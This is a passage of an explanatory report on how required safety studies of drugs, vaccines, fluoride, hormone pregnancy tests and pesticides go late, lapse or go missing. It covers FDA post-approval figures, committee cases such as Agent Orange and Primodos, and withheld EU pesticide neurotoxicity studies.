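|---|---|---|---|
| Studies in children | 620 | 252 | 41% |
| Safety risks | 885 | 218 | 25% |
| Confirming an accelerated approval | 113 | 19 | 17% |
| Approval based on animal tests | 18 | 0 | 0% |

Studies in children make up more than half of all studies behind schedule. Only 83 were running on time, while 249 were delayed. These figures also understate the delays because an extension for a study in children, unlike one for other requirements, replaces the original due date and puts the company back on schedule. The 252 were late even under this more generous rule.

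The differences partly fit the view that enforcement matters, since for years the FDA's main response to a late study in children was just a letter.

The differences could also arise because some studies are harder to do. Researchers often have to wait for safety results in adults before giving a drug to children, and many diseases that are common in adults are rare in children. Confirmatory trials also have an advantage because many are already running when the FDA approves the drug. The table doesn't show how much each of these causes contributes.

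Its 17% for accelerated approvals also looks much better than the inspector general's 2022 finding that 35 of 104 applications with incomplete trials were late. The inspector general counted an application as late if even one of its trials was overdue.

### Trials that companies finished and published

Siebert and colleagues found the most favourable result of the recent counts, with companies completing 76 of 88 trials (86%). Al-Faruque's article opens by saying that companies completed the work for nearly nine out of ten drugs, but the figure is for trials.

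This is far above the 35% of fiscal 2018 requirements that companies had fulfilled, mainly because the two counts cover different things. Only 59 of the 370 drugs the researchers began with had a qualifying trial. The FDA has set an average of 299 requirements a year since fiscal 2018, so 88 trials is about three and a half months' worth. Its requirements also include animal tests and other studies that aren't trials in patients. A trial can be complete long before the FDA has read the final report and marked the requirement as fulfilled.

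The 86% completion rate also makes more sense if many of the 88 trials were already under way when the FDA approved the drugs. The researchers counted completions up to the end of 2023, and the FDA approved some of the drugs that same year. A company could hardly design, run and finish a large new trial within a few months of approval. The rate is good evidence that companies usually finish trials already under way at approval, but weak evidence about whether they finish studies they have yet to start.

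The researchers then searched for results up to the end of 2025, which gave companies at least two years after completion to report them. They found results for 67 of the 76 completed trials. Companies had promised 88 trials in total, including 12 that were unfinished, so doctors and patients could read the results of 76% of the promised trials.

Results were available for 75% of safety trials, compared with 94% of trials testing whether the drug worked. Only nine of the completed trials had no published results, so a few more publications would close much of the gap. Siebert and colleagues also noted long waits for publication, especially for studies in children, and said that recruitment and peer review, as well as company decisions, can cause delays.

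### Devices and unequal delays

The FDA's drug figures don't include medical devices, which the agency tracks in separate databases. KFF Health News found dozens of studies behind schedule in those databases, so the total for drugs and devices must be higher than the drug counts alone.

The study of the Scandinavian Total Ankle Replacement had only 142 patients, well short of its planned minimum of 500, but its results were still worrying. Almost half of the patients had at least one adverse event, and the FDA's page lists dozens of repeat operations, revisions and removals. With 142 patients, researchers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a complication that affects about 1 patient in 50. With 500, they would have the same chance of seeing one that affects about 1 in 170. The shortfall matters most for rarer harms, since the common ones are already visible.

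Any count also gives equal weight to studies of very different importance. Pfizer's study of Paxlovid in pregnant women is one of almost 600 entries, and one of at least 250 whose results are overdue. It counts the same as the study of Oxaydo, a drug that is no longer sold, even though pregnant women with covid have to decide without the results whether to take Paxlovid.

Many more studies are on the way. In April 2026 the FDA approved Eli Lilly's weight-loss drug Foundayo under a programme that aims to review applications in one to two months. The agency required Lilly to study several risks after approval, including heart problems, liver injury, and birth defects, miscarriages and stillbirths after exposure to the drug in pregnancy. Two months earlier, FDA leaders had announced that the agency would by default require one clinical trial for approval instead of two. They denied that this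 would compromise safety or effectiveness. Kesselheim told KFF Health News that less testing before approval "will inevitably put a lot of pressure on the post-approval system". If that leads the FDA to require more studies, the official on-schedule rate could rise at first, because each new study counts as on schedule until it misses a deadline.

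## How committees drop studies in private and disclose it late

The FDA's figures exist because each study it orders has a database entry and an original schedule. Studies promised by expert committees or working groups of officials usually have neither, so nobody can count how many are late. These studies come to light one at a time, often because somebody sued or an archive opened.

### How a study can lapse without a decision

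A committee can drop a study in private and disclose it late without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a committee hears that a common medicine may affect the fetus.

1. In March the committee agrees that the question "needs further study", and a press release says so. The minutes name nobody to run the study, no budget and no date.
2. In June the chair refers the matter to a subgroup, which is to work out a design.
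3. In September the subgroup meets in private. It finds that a good study would cost more than the committee can spend, and its members can't agree on a cheaper one.
4. The next set of minutes lists the item as "under review", and the set after that as "deferred".
5. A year later, half the members finish their terms. Their successors receive an agenda on which the item no longer appears.
6. Three years later a journalist asks for the results. An official searches the files and replies that there are none.

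Most of these steps are sensible, since a full committee can't design a trial in a meeting and fixed terms bring in new experts. But nobody ever voted to drop the study, so there was no decision to announce and no date from which to measure a delay. The first step causes most of the harm, because the March minutes didn't name a person or a deadline. If they had, the item would have had to come back to the committee, and somebody would have had to explain what had happened to it.

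Only some such lapses are cover-ups, though outsiders who discover them often use that word. Concealment here means that people who knew of a decision or a result kept it from others who had good reason to want it. Neglect means that nobody did the work or checked whether anyone else had. In a slow review, the work continues and the results eventually appear. A missed duty of any kind doesn't show whether the product was harmful.

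### What US law lets committees keep private

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires each US advisory committee to file a charter stating its duties and, generally, to announce its meetings and let the public attend, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*.

Much of a committee's work falls outside these requirements. Under GSA's rules for administering the Act, *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001), a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee is not legally an advisory committee, so none of the Act's requirements apply to it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also exempts preparatory work by two or more members. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* notes that critics have questioned how that exemption applies to emails between members. The regulation's section headings have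 since changed, but Counsel Stack's list still includes one for activities exempt from notice and open meetings.

An agency head can also close a full meeting on grounds set out in another law, for example to protect trade secrets. The agency must give a copy of its decision to close the meeting to anyone who asks. The public can therefore learn that a meeting was closed, and why, without learning what the members said.

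Subcommittees must meet in public if they advise the agency directly, or if the parent committee will adopt their recommendations without discussing them. This safeguard works when a subcommittee proposes something, but a subcommittee that gives up on a study may recommend nothing, which leaves the parent committee with nothing to discuss in public.

The Act doesn't apply to groups whose members are all federal employees. Much of the private discussion in the three American cases below took place among such employees, so the open-meeting rules would not have exposed it.

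Anyone can request the documents afterwards under the Freedom of Information Act, but its fifth exemption lets agencies withhold internal documents that are predecisional (written before the agency settled its position) and deliberative (part of the discussion). In United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club (2021), the Supreme Court held that a draft does not become a final decision merely because nothing came after it. Many studies are abandoned because officials discuss them, lose interest and never decide anything, and every memo about such a study may be exempt.

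Under the exemption, agencies generally still have to release purely factual passages. They can withhold material only if they foresee some harm from disclosing it, and the protection for deliberations ends after 25 years.

The main argument for privacy is that it encourages candour. A scientist who thinks a colleague's protocol is poor, or that a popular project wastes money, is more likely to say so if the remark won't appear in a newspaper. Committees also look into many suspicions that turn out to be wrong, and publishing each one could frighten patients into stopping medicines they need. These are good reasons to protect drafts and individual remarks, but much weaker reasons to hide that a study has stopped, because a one-line notice with a date and a reason wouldn't reveal who argued for what.

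### The Agent Orange study

During the Vietnam War, US forces sprayed Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin, to destroy the vegetation that hid enemy fighters. In 1979 Congress required a study of its effects on veterans' health, and the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) later took over the work. The veterans' department gave the CDC $70.4 million for its research, according to *Agent Orange Studies* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The CDC planned one study of military service in Vietnam generally, one of rare cancers, and one of Agent Orange itself.

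The study of Agent Orange depended on knowing which soldiers had been near the spraying. That meant matching records of the spraying with records of where troops had been, and the troop records had gaps.

A small group of officials argued over whether those gaps made the study impossible. According to Time's *A Cover-Up on Agent Orange?*, Vernon Houk of the CDC objected that the records were inadequate. Carl Keller, who chaired a White House science panel, and several of its members believed that Houk had already decided against the study and wanted to blame the Pentagon. The defense secretary then asked John Murray, a retired general, to review the records. After four months Murray thought they were useful, but he wasn't a scientist and didn't feel competent to rebut the objections, and he suggested cancelling the project.

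The public heard about doubts over the Agent Orange study before the government cancelled it. In August 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Data Held Too Incomplete for Study of Agent Orange* reported the science panel's conclusion that incomplete records might make an acceptable study impossible. According to GAO, the government cancelled the study in 1987 after a CDC validation study indicated that military records could not accurately establish exposure. The CDC completed the other two studies in 1990.

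The validation study was real evidence. CDC researchers measured dioxin in the blood of 646 veterans who had served in heavily sprayed areas and 97 who had never been to Vietnam, and found almost the same average in both groups. But they took the samples about 20 years after the spraying. If dioxin in the body halves about every seven years, only about a seventh would have been left, and a modest exposure would have been hard to distinguish from the background level.

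The White House didn't hear that other experts disagreed with the CDC. The Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academy of Sciences, had sent the CDC a report by consultants who thought the Pentagon's records group was fully capable of "determining locations and filling gaps". Neither Murray nor the White House knew of the report, according to Time. The institute also reviewed the CDC's later work and urged the agency to delete each of its major conclusions because the evidence did not support them. The White House never received that review either, Time reports.

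Congress made much of this public. The House Government Operations Committee released a report on the affair in August 1990, according to the veterans' website *The Story of Agent Orange*. The committee charged the Reagan administration with obstructing the study, the Bangor Daily News reported. Veterans' groups believed the government wanted to avoid hundreds of millions of dollars in health care and disability claims. A month later, GAO's audit found that the CDC had wasted money by awarding contracts too early and managing them badly, which is evidence of poor administration rather than a cover-up.

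Houk maintained that his objections were purely scientific, and that the CDC would have gone ahead if it could have found enough exposed people. In *The Political Science of Agent Orange and Dioxin*, Gough attributes much of the pressure over Agent Orange to television, campaigners' fundraising, lawyers looking for companies to sue, and officials who wanted to extend their agencies' reach. If he is right, the demand for a study was weak evidence that anyone could do a good one.

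Later research weakens the claim that the study was impossible. In 2003 Jeanne Stellman and colleagues published in Nature a detailed reconstruction of the spraying. They built a model that combined flight paths with troop locations to estimate how close each unit had been to the spray, and in 2008 an Institute of Medicine panel recommended trying it in studies of veterans' health. The model doesn't estimate how much dioxin people absorbed, so it doesn't fully answer Houk's objection. It also benefited from better computing, but Steven and Jeanne Stellman had published an earlier method in 1986, the year before the study was cancelled.

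The cancellation was therefore public, and officials gave a reason for it. The evidence of concealment concerns the contrary advice, which did not reach the decision-makers. Whether anyone at the CDC meant to keep it from them is still disputed.

The missing study then affected how the government read the rest of the evidence. HHS (1988), a set of papers for the White House's Agent Orange Working Group, states that "no major health effects" could be associated with exposure to Agent Orange in Vietnam, and recommends closing the group once two remaining studies were finished. Houk by then chaired the group's science panel. The Reagan and Bush administrations refused compensation for most of the illnesses because nobody had proved a link. Critics told Time that this proof was missing because there had been no serious large study of exposed veterans.

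### The Task Force on Safer Childhood Vaccines

Congress created the Task Force on Safer Childhood Vaccines in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, with the heads of the NIH, the FDA and the CDC as members. The Act also required the health secretary to report to Congress every two years on what the department had done to make childhood vaccines safer.

The department disbanded the task force in 1998, according to Reuters. TechTarget's *HHS restores defunct task force on childhood vaccine safety* reports instead that the group gradually became inactive because successive administrations had no interest in it. The task force had no appointed members and no federal funding. Both accounts may be true, since a department can formally close a group that has already stopped working.

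The secretary still had a duty to report to Congress after the task force ended. In 2018 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then a campaigner against vaccines, filed a complaint after the department failed to answer freedom of information requests for the reports, according to BioSpace's *Kennedy Revives Childhood Vaccines Safety Group, Led by NIH’s Bhattacharya*. The case ended that summer with a court-approved agreement stating that the department had searched its records and found no such reports. With one due every two years from 1989, there should have been about 15 by then.

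The public learned of the gap 20 years after the task force closed, and only because of a court case. Congress could in principle have noticed much earlier, because its committees were supposed to receive the reports.

In July 2025 Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy had co-founded, sued him as health secretary for leaving the task force dormant. On 14 August his department announced that it was reinstating the task force and that the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, would lead it (HHS, 2025). CIDRAP's *HHS revives childhood vaccine safety task force* says the task force will recommend ways to develop vaccines with fewer and milder adverse reactions and to improve the reporting of reactions.

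During the long gap in reports, according to TechTarget, the CDC's vaccine committee and another federal advisory committee took the lead on vaccine safety and the vaccination schedule. The missing reports therefore don't show that nobody was monitoring safety, or that vaccines are unsafe. But the department was still required to produce them, and if they had become redundant, it could have asked Congress to repeal the requirement.

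All this looks like neglect rather than concealment. The court agreement suggests that nobody had written the reports, in which case the department had no bad results to hide.

Now that the task force has returned, Georges Benjamin of the American Public Health Association fears that Kennedy will "engineer the outcome" he wants, according to Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.'s Revived Vaccine Panel Poised to Endorse His Skepticism*. The department replied that career scientists would follow the evidence. It has also said that the group will report to Congress every two years, so outsiders can check whether it meets that deadline.

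### The fluoride report

The National Toxicology Program (NTP), a federal research programme, accepted a nomination in 2015 to review the health effects of fluoride, which many American towns add to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. According to Taylor (2024), a set of slides on the project, a first review in 2016 covered only animal studies and found low to moderate evidence of harm to learning and memory. The NTP then began a second review that also covered effects on people, including on children's developing brains.

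Delaying the NTP's final report would also delay a lawsuit against another part of the government, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Campaigners had asked the EPA to act against fluoride in drinking water, and sued when it refused. The case went to trial in June 2020 but stopped partway through. In January 2022 the judge indicated that he would not continue until the NTP had published the report, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Lawsuit Forces Early Release of NTP’s Draft Report on Fluoride*.

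The NTP planned to publish in May 2022, according to Mother Jones' *Health Officials Delayed Report Linking Fluoride to Brain Harm* (2023). Instead, on 13 May, Rachel Levine, the assistant secretary for health, invited ten officials to a half-hour briefing on the report, set for 1 June, according to emails the health department later released. HHS's *ASH Briefing on Fluoride* (2022) lists the ten, who came from her own office, the NIH, the CDC and the FDA and included two from the government's dental research institute.

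Two days after the briefing, a CDC official wrote that Levine had intervened to stop the release, according to Broze, in *Internal CDC Emails Claim Assistant Secretary For Health Blocked Release*. Broze is an independent writer, and the official was passing on what she understood, so the email is weaker evidence than an order from Levine would be. But the discussions went on for months. HHS's *Fluoride Discussion* (2022) shows that on 29 June the dental institute's director returned a summary for officials, not the NTP's report itself, with "minor edits" and two comments. HHS's *Fluoride Discussion 3* (2022) shows Levine and her staff exchanging information in August.

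The public found out through the courts. The judge let the case proceed without a final report, which allowed the campaigners to obtain the draft. A court order kept it confidential at first because the EPA objected to releasing anything but the final version. The draft became public in March 2023, about ten months after the planned release. Many of the emails came out through a freedom of information request made in November 2022 and the litigation that followed. HHS's *FOIA Request from Kristin Lavelle* indexes them.

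The NTP published the final report on 21 August 2024, 27 months late. It concluded with moderate confidence that higher fluoride exposure is associated with lower IQ in children. The Campaign for Dental Health's *Troubled Government Report Finally Sees the Light of Day* pointed out that "higher" meant drinking water with more than 1.5 milligrams per litre, about twice the level US fluoridation programmes use. The report did not assess those programmes. A federal court went further that year, finding that fluoride exposure presented an unreasonable risk under the law on toxic chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Development of Federal Recommendations and Regulations for Fluoride in Drinking Water*.

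Defenders of the delay can reasonably argue that the report needed more work. Reviewers from the National Academies had found in 2020, and again in 2021, that drafts did not adequately support their conclusions, and the NTP had dropped its formal classification of fluoride as a hazard. Officials responsible for dental health also had reason to fear that newspapers would ignore the difference between 1.5 milligrams and the usual 0.7. These concerns might justify another round of review or a careful press release, but they don't explain why the department failed to announce that the report was on hold and give the reason.

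If the CDC email is accurate, officials concealed the hold for those ten months. The remaining 17 months look more like slow review, because by then anyone could read the draft and see what the argument was about.

### Primodos

Primodos was a hormone pill that British doctors used as a pregnancy test from the 1950s. A woman took two tablets, and if she didn't bleed within a few days, the doctor assumed she was pregnant. In 1966 a government subcommittee asked outside experts about such pills. A Sheffield pathologist replied that they were unreliable and might cause miscarriages, according to the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review's *Annex E. Hormonal Pregnancy Tests Supporting Information*. An Edinburgh specialist reported 12 abortions among 83 pregnant women who had taken a similar product. The subcommittee recommended laboratory tests. Hospitals began to offer these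 to family doctors in 1967, but the letters announcing the service did not advise against the pills.

That year Isabel Gal, a paediatrician, compared 100 mothers of babies with defects of the brain or spine with 100 mothers of healthy babies. More of the first group had taken a hormone pregnancy test, a statistically significant difference. The Committee on Safety of Drugs, which advised the government, thought her groups were too different to compare. It told the press that further work was needed to determine whether the drugs were completely safe. This was close to a promise, but it gave no deadline. *First Do No Harm* (2020), the report of the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review chaired by Baroness Cumberlege, recounts the episode.

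William Inman, the committee's senior medical officer, envisaged a good study in which pairs of similar women from the same area would be randomly assigned, one to the hormone test and the other to a laboratory test. Olszynko-Gryn, Bjørvik and colleagues (2018), in *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, found that the committee lacked the facilities and never launched it. In 1964 a paediatrician, Dr Smithells, had argued that doctors should stop using a suspect drug in early pregnancy rather than test the suspicion. That was a sound ethical reason not to run the study, but it was also a reason to stop using the pills.

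In 1969 the committee began a weaker study, which compared the drugs taken by mothers of babies with malformations and by other mothers. Inman hoped to include 2,000 affected babies a year, but he was short of money and staff and got 836 in all, over several years.

The early results pointed the same way as Gal's. By June 1970, eight of 87 affected babies had been exposed to hormones, compared with two of the healthy ones. By November 1974 the figures for hormone pregnancy tests were 23 of 136 (17%) and 9 of 149 (6%), a statistically significant difference. A synopsis for the subcommittee on adverse reactions suggested that members might want to tell the manufacturers. On 28 November the main committee, now called the Committee on Safety of Medicines, refused to tell them because it feared a leak and had heard that the study should be finished within six months. Members of the subcommittee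 objected that critics could accuse them of withholding a warning "merely to enable a study to be prepared for publication". In January 1975, apparently without the main committee's approval, Inman told Schering, which made Primodos.

The public learned of this in April 1975, when Inman and his colleagues published preliminary results and a television programme criticised the committee. The committee warned doctors on 5 June, after regulators abroad had acted. The full study, which was supposedly six months from completion in 1974, appeared in October 1977. Schering took Primodos off the British market in 1978.

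If the pills were harmful, they put roughly 280,000 to 350,000 pregnancies at risk between 1968 and 1974. Schering and Roussel, which held over 90% of the market, sold about 3.5 million packs in those years, mostly for pregnancy testing or missed periods. A Schering doctor estimated that only a tenth of the women who took the pills were pregnant, which gives about 350,000 exposed pregnancies. Inman's own estimate of 40,000 a year gives 280,000.

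The committee could have acted against hormone pregnancy tests without finishing its study, but in practice the unfinished study became a reason to wait. Norway's regulator withdrew approval for them in 1970 because harmless tests were available. The Cumberlege review concluded that Britain should have done the same in 1967. Inman privately agreed with Gal that the hormone tests weren't useful enough to justify even a slight risk.

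The government also lost some knowledge of earlier decisions when it reorganised. In February 1970 a committee on prescribing asked Schering to stop recommending Primodos as a pregnancy test, and the company agreed. Nobody told doctors directly, and the government disbanded the committee later that year. In 1974 members of the adverse reactions subcommittee seemed unaware of the change. The file that might explain the committee's request is missing.

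Inman admitted in 1975 that the committee was "defenceless" over the eight years between Gal's paper and the committee's first warning. He later blamed a lack of equipment and staff and the higher priority of other drug problems. He also defended the decision not to act. In 1969 news had leaked from a confidential briefing about blood clots and the contraceptive pill, and Inman later linked the scare to 100,000 unwanted babies. Hormone pregnancy tests contained similar hormones, so he feared another panic. He also thought that women who had already had a baby with a malformation were more likely both to take the test and to have another affected child. That was a serious objection to the early figures, but in the full study the difference remained significant even after excluding women with a personal or family history of malformations.

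Most of the eight years therefore look like neglect and slow review by an understaffed committee. But for the five months from November 1974, the main committee deliberately withheld a significant result from manufacturers and doctors. A more serious allegation appears in a 1978 Schering memo, which says that Inman had destroyed the study's records, or made them unrecognisable, so that individual claimants couldn't use them. The memo is a company's second-hand account, but the review considered it consistent with how Inman had described handling an earlier, unrelated demand for records, when he said he was protecting patients' confidentiality.

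Whether Primodos caused malformations is still disputed. In 2017 an expert group for the Commission on Human Medicines concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link. *Hormone Pregnancy Tests and the Search for Justice*, published by Trust the Evidence, reports a reanalysis of the group's data that found 34% higher odds of a malformation after exposure (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but accepts that such studies can't establish cause. In 2023 a court dismissed claims by more than 170 people because they had no new evidence of causation.

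The government apologised in 2020 but has not paid redress. In October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, committed to pursuing justice for the families. The Health and Social Care Committee's *Primodos* (2026) announces an evidence session for 16 December 2026, where MPs intend to question experts, campaigners and a minister about the government's position on redress.

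## Whether the missing studies are the unfavourable ones

In November 1974 Britain's drug safety committee withheld a result that pointed to harm from hormone pregnancy tests. That case alone can't show whether missing studies usually have unfavourable results, and how much damage omissions do depends on whether they do.

Suppose companies test 100 pesticides and 30 of the tests find harm. If 26 results go missing at random, about 22 of the remaining 74 will show harm, which is still about 30%. Regulators will have less evidence than they should, but their estimate of how many pesticides are harmful will be about right. If the 26 missing results all come from tests that found harm, only 4 of the remaining 74 will show it, or about 5%. Regulators would then think the pesticides much safer than they are, and reading the available studies more carefully wouldn't correct the mistake.

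If the missing studies had bad results more often than the others, that would favour the view that companies benefit from delay over the view that studies lapse for sound reasons, but it wouldn't prove it. A company may drop a study because the product has already failed and left the market, which would make the missing studies look worse even if nobody was hiding anything. Weak enforcement should make omissions of every kind more common, but it would make bad results more likely to go missing than good ones only if somebody also had a reason to hide them.

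Companies publish safety trials less often than trials that test whether a drug works. This fits the view that companies benefit from delay, but it doesn't show what the unpublished trials found.

### Comparing American and European files

To test for bias, researchers need to read the missing studies, which is usually impossible. Pesticides are an exception because companies apply to several governments, and one government may hold a study that another never received. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) used these differences to look for missing tests of harm to the developing brain. In the standard test, a laboratory gives female rats a daily dose of the chemical during pregnancy and while they nurse. It then measures the offspring's movement, startle reflex, learning and memory, and examines their brains.

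Companies ran many of these tests for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Bjørling-Poulsen, Andersen and Grandjean (2008), in *Potential developmental neurotoxicity of pesticides used in Europe*, noted that the European Union's (EU's) safety requirements did not include them. Since 2014 EU regulators have been able to require one if other evidence points to a possible effect. But for three decades, European law had required companies to include a full and unbiased report of the studies they had already conducted, or to justify leaving something out.

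Mie and Rudén, of Stockholm University, started with four collections of studies that the EPA had received and added three studies from other sources. They kept full-scale tests that followed official guidelines. They left out pilot studies, chemicals not used in farming, and substances without an available European application file, or dossier, which left 35 studies. They looked for each study in the most recent dossier for that substance. If it wasn't there, they searched the regulators' assessment reports and meeting records for signs that it had arrived later.

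Nine of the 35 studies (26%) were missing from the dossiers. Mie and Rudén found no justification for any of the nine omissions. Four of the nine substances were in products approved in Sweden when the laboratory finished its report, so Mie and Rudén asked the Swedish Chemicals Agency whether the companies had told it about the results, and none of them had.

The true rate could be higher or lower than 26%. This method can't detect a study that a company withheld from both governments, and it doesn't count studies that went to Europe but not to the United States.

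### What the nine studies found

The table gives the main findings, mostly as regulators read them, and the position in Europe when Mie and Rudén published in June 2023.

| Substance | Sponsor and date of report | Effects on offspring | Consequence in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | Syngenta, 2005 and 2007 | Lower weight and delayed sexual maturation, even at the lowest dose | Lower limits for safe exposure |
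| Ethoprophos | Bayer, 2004 | Increased activity in male pups at every dose | Contributed to refusal of renewal |
| Pymetrozine | Syngenta, 2003 | Changes in brain measurements at every dose | Contributed to a hazard classification |
| Fluazinam | Ishihara Sangyo Kaisha, 2005 | Lower weight; delayed sexual maturation in males | Under review |
| Glyphosate trimesium | Syngenta, 2001 | Reduced activity at the two higher doses | Under review |
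| Pyridaben | Nissan Chemical, 2007 | Lower weight at the two higher doses | Under review |
| Fenamidone | Bayer, 2005 | Lower weight at the top dose; possible increase in activity | None; renewal refused for other reasons |
| Fenamiphos | Probably Bayer, 2004 | Only inhibition of an enzyme in the blood, at the top dose | None; renewal refused for other reasons |
| Buprofezin | Unknown, about 2002 | Unknown | Under review |

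Three of the studies affected regulators' decisions once the regulators obtained them. Mie and Rudén judged that another four could affect an exposure limit or a hazard classification. They set a low threshold for this judgement because the law requires information on "potentially" harmful effects.

The clearest case of an omission that mattered involves the insecticide abamectin. Syngenta did not submit a safety study of it before the EU first approved abamectin in 2008. A group of other companies applied for renewal in 2016, and their dossier did not mention the study. Austria, which was assessing the application, then requested it from Syngenta. When the EU renewed the approval in March 2023, it took account of new, lower exposure limits based on the study. Some earlier uses, such as on apples, could lead to exposure above those limits.

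Nobody yet knows how much the omission matters for fluazinam, a fungicide. Researchers sampled grass at 24 sites on children's playgrounds near orchards and vineyards in northern Italy, and found fluazinam at 12 of them in summer. This doesn't show that any child was harmed, but the Italian authorities had to judge the risk without a study of the fungicide's effects on the developing brain, even though one had existed since 2005.

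The fenamiphos study is a counterexample. It found no harm to brain development that concerned European regulators, apart from the enzyme effect at the top dose. But AMVAC, which had bought the product from Bayer, left the study out and asked to be excused from any requirement to do one. A company would seem to gain little by hiding a reassuring result, so the study may have been overlooked when the product changed hands.

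These results are troubling, but they don't establish that the missing studies were less favourable than the disclosed ones. Mie and Rudén rated only the nine missing studies for regulatory importance, not the 26 in the dossiers. Some of those 26 probably found harm too, since toxicologists normally choose a top dose high enough to produce some effect. The EPA used the disclosed study of lambda-cyhalothrin when deciding on an extra safety margin for infants and children, according to Mangas, Spilioti and colleagues (2025), in *European Food Safety Authority database for in vivo developmental neurotoxicity studies*.

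Excluding buprofezin, seven of the eight missing studies had an actual or possible regulatory effect. That proportion would differ significantly from the proportion among the 26 disclosed studies (two-sided Fisher's exact test) only if 11 or fewer of the disclosed studies had such an effect. If 12 did, chance would be a plausible explanation for the difference.

### The glyphosate study

Mie and Rudén began their search after learning of one missing study, a 2001 test of glyphosate trimesium, which is one of several salts of the weedkiller glyphosate. They described the case in a commentary, *What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022).

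The laboratory gave pregnant rats 0, 10, 25 or 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, from the seventh day of pregnancy until 11 days after birth. At 14 days old, the offspring in the two higher-dose groups moved 45% to 72% less than those in the untreated group. Their mothers showed no harmful effects. The laboratory reported the difference but dismissed it as incidental. The EPA reviewed the study in 2005, disagreed, and set 10 milligrams as the highest dose without harm to the offspring.

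At the time, the EU based its acceptable daily intake for glyphosate trimesium on a harmless dose of 21 milligrams in rats, and its intake for glyphosate on a harmless dose of 31 milligrams. If European regulators had used the new study in the same way as the older ones, they would have roughly halved the acceptable intake of the trimesium salt. Mie and Rudén argue that the law required the company to report the result immediately in 2001, because it was new information on a potentially dangerous effect. They also argue that the result belonged in the dossier that a group of companies including Syngenta submitted in 2020 to renew glyphosate's approval.

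The second claim is harder to judge. Glyphosate trimesium separates into glyphosate and trimesium in water, and therefore in the body, so the study can't show which of them caused the effect. Products containing trimesium had left the Swedish market by 2007. European authorities had also decided during their first evaluation, more than 20 years earlier, not to use data on the trimesium salt to assess glyphosate. Mie and Rudén reply that this decision assumed regulators had each type of study for both forms. The 2020 dossier contained no guideline study of glyphosate's effects on the developing brain, so the trimesium study was the nearest substitute. They think a regulator, not a company, should have decided whether it was relevant.

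The European Chemicals Agency later confirmed the effects but said it couldn't tell whether the salt or impurities had caused them. Mie and Rudén think the agency mistook water in the sample for an impurity. The agency left the study out of its assessment of whether glyphosate harms development, noting that companies no longer sold this salt. The original omission clearly deprived regulators of evidence about trimesium products when they were on sale, but what it means for glyphosate today is unresolved.

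### What the companies replied

Bayer and Syngenta, which each sponsored three of the nine studies, rejected the conclusions. *Firms withheld pesticide toxicity data from EU* (Lawler, 2023) reports that Syngenta told AFP it had complied with all EU and Swiss data requests and had produced the studies to meet American guidelines. At a European Parliament hearing that July, Syngenta's representative said the rules require only relevant data (Kottmayer, *ENVI holds hearing on disclosing pesticide toxicity*).

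Bayer's *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies* answers in more detail:

- **Fenamiphos.** The laboratory finished the study in 2004, after the European evaluation had begun, and found effects only at doses well above the European limits. European regulators later agreed that it raised no new concern.
- **Fenamidone.** European rules did not require the study, and Bayer says it told the authorities that the study existed. Mie and Rudén found that the dossier didn't include it and alerted the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) themselves in October 2022.
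- **Ethoprophos.** Bayer says the study was unfinished at the time of the European evaluation and that its results matched those of a study already submitted.

The two accounts of ethoprophos conflict. Mie and Rudén say the laboratory reported the study in 2004 and that a European evaluation from April 2005 discussed it without identifying any behavioural effects. An American review three months earlier had found such effects at every dose. When AMVAC applied for renewal in 2016, its dossier summarised seven other studies of reproduction and development that Bayer had once submitted, but not this one. Bayer says it had passed all its studies to AMVAC in 2010. If so, Bayer was not responsible for the omission from the 2016 dossier, though it might still have had a duty to report the American findings earlier.

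Bayer also argues more generally that, once a product is approved, the law requires a company to report only information suggesting that the product no longer meets the approval criteria. Bayer says it applied the same standard while an application was under review. If companies applied that standard perfectly, the studies they kept back would be reassuring, which is the opposite of what critics suspect.

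The company decides which results are reassuring, and a regulator may disagree. Mie and Rudén could compare the laboratory's conclusion about offspring with a regulator's in six cases. In four, the regulator found harm at a lower dose. In a fifth, the two agreed on the dose, but the regulator identified a more serious effect. A company could therefore bias the evidence without meaning to conceal anything, by withholding a study that it considered reassuring but a regulator would find worrying.

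A submitted study can also leave the important question open, as happened with fenamidone. Earlier tests had suggested that the substance affected brain weight in one strain of rat. The EPA asked Bayer to run the developmental study in that strain, but Bayer used another, and the agency asked it to repeat part of the work. Mie and Rudén want regulators to commission these tests from laboratories at the companies' expense, partly to prevent such problems.

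### What European authorities did next

The European Commission considered that Bayer and Syngenta had breached their legal obligations, according to Chemistry World's *Finding the line between commercially sensitive information and public and environmental protection*. The Commission administers the rules, but its view is not a court judgment. Germany's risk assessment institute, the BfR, was more cautious in its *Study on the transparent approval of plant protection products* (2023). It pointed out that the law requires a study of this kind only when there is evidence of a possible effect, but said companies should generally submit every study they have. When the institute assesses a pesticide for the EU, it already checks American reports for studies missing from the European file.

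Since March 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA of new studies before or when the studies start. This makes it much harder to hide a new study but doesn't reveal old ones. Mie and Rudén counted 318 approved substances, of which only four had first been approved in the previous five years, and companies applying for renewal don't usually repeat old tests. For many years, therefore, regulators will rely mostly on studies that predate the rule.

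Mie and Rudén knew of no European country that had prosecuted a pesticide company for withholding an older study. In the United States, GlaxoSmithKline accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million in 2012 for failing to submit safety data on the diabetes drug Avandia.

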